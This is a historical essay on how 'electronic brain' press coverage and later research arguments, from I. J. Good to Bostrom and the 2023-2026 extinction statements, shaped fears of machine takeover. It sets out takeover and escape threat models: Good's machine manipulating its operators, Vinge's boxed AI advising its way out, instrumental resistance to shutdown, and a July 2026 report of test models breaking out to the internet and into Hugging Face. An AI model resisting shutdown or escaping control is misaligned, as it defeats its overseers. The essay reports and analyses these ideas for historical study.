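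Tympas's post includes a story from the *Atlanta Journal* of 25 July 1948. Steel power lines in India had rusted and fallen during the war, when paint was scarce, and a power company needed to send the same amount of electricity over the remaining lines. It took the problem to an "electromechanical brain" at Georgia Tech, which the reporter also called a "giant brain". The machine was a network analyzer, essentially a scale model of a power grid that engineers could measure. Tympas pointed out that Edmund Berkeley could have read such stories while preparing *Giant Brains*.

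The Atlanta story appeared two years after ENIAC, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the name came before the computer. Tympas relied on the older devices to show that. His argument explains the name well, but it doesn't explain why people worried that computers would take over, since nobody seems to have had that fear about slide rules.

### The ENIAC headlines

In "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993), C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist at George Washington University, used opinion polls and an analysis of newspapers to argue that journalists had shaped the public's idea of the computer through misleading metaphors and exaggeration. She used part of that work in a second article, "ENIAC" (1995), which focused on the public unveiling of the ENIAC computer.

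Martin's sample for the second article was 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. The newspapers ranged from *The New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to the *Youngstown Vindicator*. She found the articles among the court documents from Sperry Rand v. Honeywell, a lawsuit over the ENIAC patent, and assumed that they were representative. She mostly analysed only the headlines, because earlier research had found that headlines attract readers and shape their opinions. She looked at the nouns, adjectives and verbs that headline writers used to describe the machine and its actions. The recurring names were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

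She published examples of each type but no totals, so her article does not show whether "brain" was more common than "calculator". More than half of the 36 headlines she lists are about speed, such as "100-Year Problem Done in 2 Hours". None forecasts that machines will rule, replace or kill people. The most sinister phrase, "mathematical Frankenstein", comes from the text of a *Los Alamos Times* article that praised the machine for covering in one stride what would take a man days, and for making none of his mistakes.

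ENIAC's builders had encouraged this coverage. Martin writes that Vannevar Bush, Howard Aiken and George Stibitz, who led rival calculator projects, considered ENIAC a waste of public money. The builders hoped a dramatic press conference would answer them and help win funds for the next machine. Arthur Burks, the mathematician who ran the demonstration, announced he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. The machine finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then calculated in 20 seconds the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. Newspapers passed over the group photograph of the eight men responsible and printed pictures of a room full of wires and lights, in which the small human figures seemed to Martin to be serving the machine.

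Martin concluded that the press conference transformed the public's idea of a computer and influenced it for decades. This is hard to reconcile with Tympas's argument that the talk of brains was already familiar. Martin's sample can't show who is right because it contains nothing from before 1946. The familiar talk of brains and the press conference probably reinforced each other.

### What the scientists contributed

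According to Martin, the computer builders tried to correct the newspapers. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine freed scientists from drudgery but did not replace original thought. In October 1946 he explained to a high school student that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, so someone who knew algebra had to decide what arithmetic it should do.

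But some of the exaggeration came from official sources, and reporters could repeat it without distorting what they had been told. On 6 November 1946, the day before *The Times* printed Douglas Hartree's protest against the term "electronic brain", the British government's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research issued a press release about the ACE. According to its title, the National Physical Laboratory had designed "a New Automatic Brain".

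Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, criticised Martin for overlooking how much researchers themselves had spread the myth. They studied two magazines in which scientists wrote for a wider audience, collecting 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from the British *New Scientist*, all published between 1950 and 1975. They then closely read about 100 highly relevant articles from each magazine.

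They found that writers constantly described machines in words normally used for people and animals. In *Scientific American* in 1950, Grey Walter, the neurologist who had told a Bristol audience about a fortune-telling brain, suggested that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. Five years later, the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in the same magazine that he knew of no conclusive evidence for "an essential gap between man and a machine". A 1971 report in *New Scientist* was headlined "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling", but the robot had only a sense of touch.

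Writers also treated the machines' shortcomings as problems that researchers would soon solve. A contributor to *New Scientist* in 1964 was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busiest parts of a city. A 1960 article raised the hope that artificial intelligence might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system.

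Natale and Ballatore's most original claim is that critics kept the myth alive. They compare the subject with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal phenomena, where believers and sceptics need each other to keep the debate going. A later chapter, *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023), returns to this idea and describes the dream of a thinking machine as a series of failures and revivals. The claim is plausible for newspapers, where a warning followed by a denial made a better story than either alone. But some ideas do not survive criticism, and a proper test would have to compare thinking machines with those.

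Their study shows that researchers used this language, but not how often, because they chose articles for relevance. Most readers of these magazines were scientists and engineers, so the study also can't show that popular reporters took the language from researchers. The newspapers are better evidence of that. Warren McCulloch, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all gave reporters alarming material directly, though headline writers and reporters often made it sound worse.

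The press could also credit the same striking remark to different people. The *Daily Telegraph* had credited Hartree with the remark about decrying human reason and Nazism, but an American article of November 1946, quoted by Martin, attributed it to Alan Turing. Reassurances circulated in the same way. Wiener told a newspaper in 1950 that a mechanical brain would need a skyscraper and the power of Niagara, and a year later the physicist Louis Ridenour used almost the same comparison in *Scientific American*.

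### Fear for jobs

The historian Charles Yood looked to offices for the origins of the fear. In the summer of 2000, as a doctoral student, he found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives in Somers, New York. Penn State, his university, described the work in *Attack of the Giant Brains*.

Yood thought many small things had made computers look threatening. One was the feasibility study that a company usually conducted before buying a computer. Efficiency experts asked clerks to explain the routine parts of their jobs to see which parts a computer might do. After spending hours describing their work for this purpose, the clerks did not believe managers who promised that nobody would lose a job.

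Few of them lost their jobs, at least officially. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied 20 companies in which a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, and found that only nine had been laid off, about one in 300. Yood considers the figure a little misleading. Some companies moved people to other departments, and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women on staff. A clerk who saw that colleagues who left were not replaced still had some reason to worry.

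The cartoons in the boxes were about the same fear. In one, an executive looks tearfully at a computer button that does the job he had when he joined the firm. In another, a boss shouts at an employee for thinking, now that the company has an electronic brain for that. The 1957 film *Desk Set* also made comedy out of the fear. Its computer dismisses the engineer who installed it, even though he isn't on the payroll, along with the head of a television network and the network's entire research department.

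Magazine editors could sell issues by writing about the worry that machines would take people's jobs. *Robots want your job! Resistance is futile!*, a post on a blog about men's adventure magazines, describes "The Frightening World of Automation", an article in the November 1959 issue of *Man's Magazine*. The cover asked working men whether automation would take their jobs. Inside, the writer speculated that hundreds of thousands of jobs would be lost, but finally assured readers that automation would never reach service businesses or the professions, including writing. The article's advanced robots included Elektro, which had a vocabulary of 77 words. A newspaper article had reported the same vocabulary nine years earlier, which suggests that writers were copying old material rather than looking at new machines.

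Yood's explanation fits the job forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s better than the first stories about mechanical brains. Companies only started installing computers in the early 1950s, and he acknowledges that people had already read a great deal about tireless mechanical brains by then. He argues that the image helped people make sense of the computer but also made them anxious about it. A clerk who had read that the computer could think had more reason to fear it than to fear a faster adding machine.

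### The atomic bomb and old plots

The atomic bomb is the obvious explanation for why people after 1945 might believe scientists could build something that would destroy everyone. Wiener and Lord Mountbatten were both thinking of scientists' responsibility when they spoke about computers. Computers were also used in nuclear weapons research. Martin notes that ENIAC's first job was a calculation for a proposed hydrogen bomb design.

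The headlines only weakly support this explanation. A headline writer at the *Norristown Times Herald* ranked ENIAC with the atomic bomb and radar among the top secrets of the war, but did so to boast that local men had helped build the "Most Amazing Machine". The extinction forecast is also older than the bomb, since the *San Antonio Light* printed Professor von Schmidt's prediction about robots in 1937. The link is clearer in the 1960s. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the rapid stockpiling of hydrogen bombs heightened fears of total annihilation, and films such as *Fail-Safe*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Colossus* showed frightening relationships between people and technology. These films appeared between 1964 and 1970, so they can't have influenced the articles of the 1940s and 1950s.

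Reporters could have taken the story from older fiction, and they often mentioned *Frankenstein* or *R.U.R.* by name. They borrowed selectively, because by the early 1960s science fiction writers had largely moved on from it. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, surveyed stories about computers for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* and found that machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be a major theme. She gave two possible reasons: her survey left out robots, which were the more natural rebels, and many writers had in any case adopted Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbade robots to harm people.

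The stories Ascher found were more often about human responsibility. In one, a computer that runs a railway causes chaos because somebody left a minor detail out of its program, much like Wiener's bottle factory. She thought the fear of domination might still disturb the public, and cited a local newspaper editorial whose writer raised the fear, then reassured readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Her survey was not exhaustive, but it suggests that newspapers were using plots from 1818 and 1920 while science fiction writers of the time had moved on to a more realistic worry.

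Fiction explains the form of the story better than its popularity. *Frankenstein* gave reporters a quick way to describe any invention that might harm its makers, and they used it in stories about unemployment and fast arithmetic as well as rebellion.

### The computer as an obedient tool

Manufacturers wanted computers to impress customers without frightening them. Thomas J. Watson, the president of IBM, insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights for the Harvard Mark I to make it look futuristic. As late as 1961, the president of Remington Rand repeated the claim that one leading American physicist with a powerful computer could outproduce 1,000 Russian engineers.

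But talk of "electronic brains" also frightened the office workers who would have to use the machines. Yood says the industry responded with a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. Penn State's article about his work does not name the companies or witnesses, or quote them. The computer was now presented to the public as a tool that did only what people told it to do. IBM's Arthur Samuel made the same argument against Wiener.

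It is hard to say how much this changed the public discussion of machine intelligence. The best evidence is an article in a collection from the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing (1977). Its writer described the belief that a computer is "an obedient intellectual slave" as a persistent myth, and a damaging one because it tended to constrain people's thinking. This is only one writer's opinion, and manufacturers did not invent the belief, since Ada Lovelace had written much the same in the nineteenth century.

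There is still good reason to think the writer was right. Reassuring readers that machines obey left disobedience as the only danger to discuss, and disobedience was easy to ridicule. The reassurance did not cover Wiener's machines, which obey bad instructions. It also did not answer people afraid of losing their jobs, because an employer can replace a clerk with a perfectly obedient machine.

Robert S. Lee's 1963 survey of American attitudes to computers, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970, suggests another limit to the message. Lee asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements and found two attitudes. In one, the computer was an instrument of human purposes, and in the other it was a relatively autonomous entity. Martin lists some of the statements that expressed the second view: computers can think as people do, there is no limit to what they can do, and "electronic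 brain machines are kind of strange and frightening".

Noble and O'Connor, summarizing Lee's work in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, explain that the two attitudes were independent. A person's agreement with one set of statements gave little indication of how they would answer the other, and the same person could easily see the computer as both a tool and a brain. A campaign could therefore have persuaded everyone that computers were useful without making them seem any less strange or powerful.

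Lee's results do not show that the newspapers created either attitude. Martin thought they had, because the picture of an awesome thinking machine matched what the press had printed for years. But films and advertisements contained the same picture, and Lee's questionnaire used the press's phrase "electronic brain machines". Lee's survey is also the earliest that Martin cites, and it came 17 years after the ENIAC headlines, so it can't show what people believed before they read them.

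When P. R. Morrison repeated the study with Australian students in the early 1980s, a negative attitude that included fears about lost jobs and the power of computers over people's lives explained most of the variation in their answers. In Lee's survey, it had been the belief that computers were a beneficial tool. These results show which opinions go together and how much people differ on them, not how many people are afraid. When Noble and O'Connor surveyed users of an Australian university library in 1984, distrust of computers again explained the most variation in the 271 usable responses, yet 95.6 per cent of the same people accepted the library's new computer catalogue.

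### Was the coverage mostly fearful?

Websites that collect old articles about computers can easily make it seem that newspapers panicked. Ghosts of DC's *Washington’s First AI Panic Happened in 1950*, a typical example, says that the press "immediately lost its mind" when the Army unveiled ENIAC, and quotes the phrase "mathematical Frankenstein" without the praise that surrounded it in the *Los Alamos Times*.

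People share old clippings because they are alarming or funny. A report that a new calculator will help to design aircraft is neither, so it usually stays in the archive. When Time covered the unveiling of ENIAC in 1946, it described how the distinguished guests ate lobster bisque and filet mignon, sat through half a dozen speeches and walked three blocks to see "the latest and greatest mechanical brain". The writer used the supposedly frightening word "brain" but was plainly not frightened. Neither this article nor a shocking headline can show what most coverage was like.

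Judging how common each tone was requires a sample chosen without regard to tone, and Martin's is the closest to one. She used the articles in the court files rather than picking ones that would look strange to modern readers. Her examples suggest that American newspapers were amazed by ENIAC and exaggerated its abilities far more than its dangers. But the files may have their own biases, since they included the personal papers of two rival inventors, who had good reason to keep articles about who had built what. Almost all the articles are about one machine in one country, and they stop before McCulloch's and Wiener's warnings appeared.

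Headlines can also mislead. The *New York Journal-American* ran the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours" over a story that reported the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking.

None of these studies measures what share of computer stories between 1946 and 1970 contained a forecast of servitude, replacement or extinction. They also don't measure whether that share rose after Wiener's books, during the automation debate of the 1960s or when jobs were scarce. None compares British newspapers with American ones or counts how often an alarming headline stood above a reassuring article. Answering these questions would take a random sample of articles about computers, including those that never used the word "brain", with the headline and text classified separately.

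## From press forecast to research argument, 1959 to 2014

Most newspaper and magazine stories about a machine takeover did not explain how machines would get from doing sums to ruling people. The British statistician I. J. Good supplied many of the missing steps. He had worked under Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, and afterwards with Turing and Max Newman at Manchester. Most of his writing on the subject appeared in publications that only specialists were likely to find.

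### Good's "explosion"

Good touched on the idea in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, while reviewing Douglas Hartree's book on calculating machines. The book left open whether a future machine might think for itself. Good replied that if a future machine could, existing ones presumably could too, given a suitable program. He guessed that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He then dropped the subject because he thought it didn't suit such a matter-of-fact book.

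He returned to it in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, a year before Norbert Wiener's lecture in Chicago. IBM printed the lecture as a research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the report is about nerve cells and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, and the forecast takes up a few lines at the end. Good imagined that engineers had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and put it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

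Good also suspected that people might get little warning, because no artificial brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size". The world would then pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt. He thought a really useful artificial brain was more likely than not within a century. If one came, he guessed it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1988.

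In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short chapter in an anthology he co-edited, Good described the route in more detail. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine at the level of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

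Good does not mention extinction in the chapter, though he thought human scientists might have to take a secondary role. He wanted only one such machine to exist, under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and connect to each other, which he considered a possible route to world government. He did not ask whether either country could still control the result.

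The best-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso is awkward because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it were already under control.

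Good was still hopeful. His opening sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the century. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, but admitted that the value might be negative because the human race might become redundant. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note from that year, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

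### The argument in steps

Good's papers contain an argument with six steps, though he never set out its premises as a list. Some of these steps had appeared in early 1950, in passages on machine rule in two American magazines.

1. **People can build a machine that equals or surpasses the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.** Time had reported this as the suggestion of unnamed "philosophical worriers".
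2. **Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine can do it.** The Saturday Evening Post had part of this in Howard Aiken's remark that the ultimate goal of calculating machines was to design other machines.
3. **The machine can design a better machine than itself, and the better machine can do the same.** The 1950 passages lacked this step. Aiken said nothing about the new machines being better designers.
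4. **The improvements come quickly, and machines leave people far behind before reaching any limit.** This was also missing. Time knew that vacuum tubes worked 1,000 times faster than nerve cells, but its own story of machine rule was about a slow shrinking of human brains.
5. **What then happens to people depends on the machines' aims.** *Time* had said that computers might develop desires, but not that their makers needed to choose the right aims beforehand.
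6. **People may be unable to correct a mistake by switching the machine off.** Neither magazine discussed this, and Good made the point only in 1970.

The missing steps connect a technical achievement to a loss of control. In the 1950 articles, machines took over either because they spontaneously wished to rebel or because humans had declined over thousands of years. Good's scenario required only a machine that was better than people at designing machines. He could also explain why past experience with obedient calculators might be a poor guide, since the change would begin once machines could improve on their designers, and would then be large and sudden.

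The fourth step of Good's argument is the least secure, so the argument is not the "simple and elegant proof" that Gizmodo called it. A machine might improve its successor only a little, and the next improvement might be harder. Good supported the step mainly with a guess about cost. In August 1962 the computer expert B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered, without giving a calculation, that if anybody could build such a machine, doubling the expenditure would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

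He had considered the possibility of a limit in a 1962 note. A brain with too many nerve cells might be impossible to organise, he wrote, just as a business or a country can be too large, but he thought there was probably no such limit. One of his fellow editors added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would solve them slowly. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection also applies to chip design if each improvement takes months of experiments.

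### Why switching off the power might fail

In "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers", published in 1970 in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good argued that human operators might not keep the machine under control. It could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians". Luke Muehlhauser quotes the paper in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

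Wiener and Marvin Minsky also doubted that an off switch would be enough, for other reasons. In Good's story, people lose the switch because they keep accepting the machine's advice, and the early advice looks reasonable. But he did not explain why the machine would mind being switched off, and without a reason the story is still close to *R.U.R.*

In the same paper, Good considered a world in which people became redundant and eventually extinct while the machines carried on. If the machines were not conscious, he wrote, this would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero. He thought that was better than many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery and the total value was negative. He wanted someone to start an association to study the subject, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. That discussion had not taken place by then, as noted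 on LessWrong, a website with many articles on AI risk.

### What later writers added

Competition between countries was already part of the argument by then. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, argued that a government that restricted a superhuman machine's information would get poor advice, while one that did not would effectively hand over control of the country. A country that accepted the machine's rule would dominate the others, so they would have to do the same or submit. This is a better explanation than Burck's in *Fortune* of why sensible people would give up control, although it assumes that the machine's advice is very good.

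Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a wider audience with *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988). He agreed that intelligent machines threatened human existence, since even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he thought people had very little choice about building them, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would come sooner or later, and only a large and capable culture would survive it. Moravec regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, so he could welcome the forecast that they would replace people. His argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who wants to stop an asteroid in order to save people, since he was prepared to see machines replace those same people.

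Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, was more worried. He presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and people can no longer foresee what will happen. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Burden and colleagues (2023) write in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Vinge drew heavily on Good but explored the consequences further, including the "physical extinction of the human race".

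Vinge's best-known addition was an argument that people could not keep such a machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with the outside world, by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. He thought that the prisoners, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a jailer who spends one minute considering a request gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare the next one. Speed does not guarantee an escape, though, because a prisoner who knows very little about the jailers could think for years without finding out what would persuade them.

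Few established scientists took this kind of forecast seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), put Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". He compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had meanwhile brought the subject back to magazines with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that could copy themselves, and he proposed giving up research that was too dangerous. He was serious, unlike Samuel Butler's letter writer, and he asked people to forgo future inventions rather than smash existing ones. His proposal needed an agreement that let each country check that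 the others were complying, because otherwise, as Wiener had long before objected, irresponsible engineers would simply carry on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concentrated on the machines' goals. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, which at first planned to build a safe superintelligence itself and only later turned to the dangers. He presented his argument to an academic audience in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He warned readers against imagining an AI as a person who would like or resent them. He argued that an AI that felt nothing about people could still kill them to use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

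It is also hard to say what goal would be safe. Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be, wherever their wishes agreed. Burden and colleagues point out that he left open how much agreement this would require.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. Building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, he also argued that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because a machine cannot achieve its final goal if someone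 turns it off or changes that goal, and it can usually achieve more with more resources. This argument gave a reason why a machine would resist being turned off, which Good had left out.

His famous example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might turn the whole earth into a paper clip factory and stop people from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paper clips. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory had no such reason to keep its owner away from the switch. Asking for only a million paper clips doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can never be completely certain that it has made a million and might go on taking resources to count them again and again.

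It is surprisingly hard to design a switch that such a machine would leave alone. Burden and colleagues summarise an analysis by Soares and colleagues, who imagined a machine that assigns a value to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected value. If finishing its task is worth 10 points and being shut down is worth 0, the machine will resist shutdown. If being shut down is worth 20, it will try to make its overseers shut it down. If its designers adjust the values so that it is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown whenever those risks do not pay off.

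All this assumes that a superintelligence would consistently try to maximize whatever it values. Burden and colleagues object that people, the most generally intelligent beings known, don't obviously behave this way. A less single-minded machine might also be less dangerous, though nobody had shown that intelligent machines would be less single-minded.

In 2002 Bostrom had also changed what counted as the danger by introducing existential risk, a category that includes both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Lasting servitude could therefore be an existential risk even if everyone survived it. The category is useful for deciding what to prevent, but a writer who calls AI an existential risk is not necessarily forecasting extinction.

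According to Burden and colleagues, *Superintelligence* received a fair amount of media coverage, won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and may have helped research and funding grow rapidly.

### Who had read whom

A resemblance between two texts does not show that the earlier one influenced the later. Better evidence is a citation, an acknowledged conversation or a borrowed sentence. Muehlhauser's timeline starts with Butler's letter, and Burden and colleagues treat the modern problem as a refined version of the fears in Butler, *Frankenstein* and Asimov, but chronology and similarity alone do not establish a single line of descent.

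On that evidence, some of the links are secure. Turing and Wiener both named Butler. Good named Turing in 1951 and cited his 1950 paper on machine intelligence in 1962, though on whether machines could think, not on whether they would take control. He may have taken the phrase "critical size" from the same paper, where Turing compared minds to an atomic pile in which a disturbance dies away below the critical size and keeps growing above it. The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's opening sentence with one word added. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all cited Good.

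Other links are much weaker. According to LessWrong, which gives no source, Good based his work on John von Neumann's. Von Neumann did say in a December 1949 lecture that machines building other machines could become "explosive" above a "critical size", wording strikingly close to Good's. But Good's 1959 reference list includes von Neumann only for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components, and both men could have taken their vocabulary from the atomic bomb. Good also reported a conversation with Wiener in 1959, but it was about who had first thought of a mathematical model of nerve cells.

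Good's reference lists of 1959, 1962 and 1965 include no newspaper or popular magazine articles. In the 1965 paper he was answering a remark made on television, and he found it curious that people made his point about the last invention "so seldom outside of science fiction". He would hardly have written this if he had learned the point from a newspaper. His closest documented contact with the press forecasts is through Hartree's book, in which Hartree complains about the press. Good probably saw stories about electronic brains while he was at Manchester, and scientists seldom cite newspapers, so the press may still have influenced him.

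Joy is a partial exception. The passage that troubled him most, which he found in a book by Kurzweil, described people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would be suicide. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. The *Washington Post* had printed his manifesto in 1995 in the hope of ending his bombing campaign. The passage closely resembles the end of *Time*'s 1950 cover story, but there is no evidence that Kaczynski took the idea from it.

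Among the older newspaper forecasts, only Butler's letter of 1863 has a documented connection to the scientists, and Turing cited its argument from *Erewhon*.

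## Extinction risk in public debate, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 two famous men brought the argument developed by Good and his successors back to general readers. In August Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers on Twitter. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and that with it "we are summoning the demon". In December the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the new software that helped him to speak, and he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

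Hawking based his warning on the idea of an intelligence explosion. People, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", he said. A species can be superseded and survive, so this explanation supports a forecast of replacement better than one of extinction. In its headline, the BBC reported him as warning that AI "could end mankind", a fair summary of the stronger of his two phrases. Neither he nor Musk was an AI researcher, and neither explained how machines would kill people.

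### Three statements in 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had used a computer that answered in fluent prose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. The letter's warning was phrased as questions, such as whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so someone could sign it without forecasting anything.

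Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Time* a week later, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes his notorious proposal to destroy the data centres of countries that broke the ban with air strikes.

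In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and industry figures signed it, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP. They included Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI; and the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

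*The New York Times* ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". The headline did not exaggerate, because the scientists had used the word "extinction" in their statement. But they gave no probability, date or mechanism, and did not ask anyone in particular to act. People who disagreed about all of these could still sign, so the statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously but gives little indication of how large they thought it was.

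### A book and a proposed ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to IBTimes Australia's summary, the book argues that nothing stops machine intelligence at the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers also "grow" modern neural networks by training them on data rather than designing each part, so they cannot inspect a network to find its plans.

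The book's title is a conditional sentence, and critics sometimes dropped the condition. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) grouped the book with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and described both as asserting that superintelligence would "almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". This description merges extinction with replacement, and it is too strong for *AI 2027*, which has an alternative ending in which the laboratories slow down and people survive. El Louadi's claim that both works draw on Good and Bostrom is better supported. He noted that their conclusion depends on an intelligence explosion, then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment, and that any of these steps might not occur.

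In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people with very different politics, including Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The preamble listed fears ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to "even potential human extinction", so a signatory could have been worried mainly about servitude.

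### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking problems when the models exploited an unknown flaw in its software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the models had targeted Hugging Face because it might hold the solutions to the problems. Anthropic reported less severe incidents of its own. Until then, people who warned about loss of control had relied mostly on thought experiments such as the paper clip factory. Now they could point to machines that had entered real companies' systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence about control, not extinction, since nobody was hurt and the agents were trying to do well in a test.

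At the end of July more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because they believed competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, though they did not yet call for the slowdown itself.

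Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea in statements to CNN. Some signatories had doubts. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that he preferred a planned approach over panic in a crisis.

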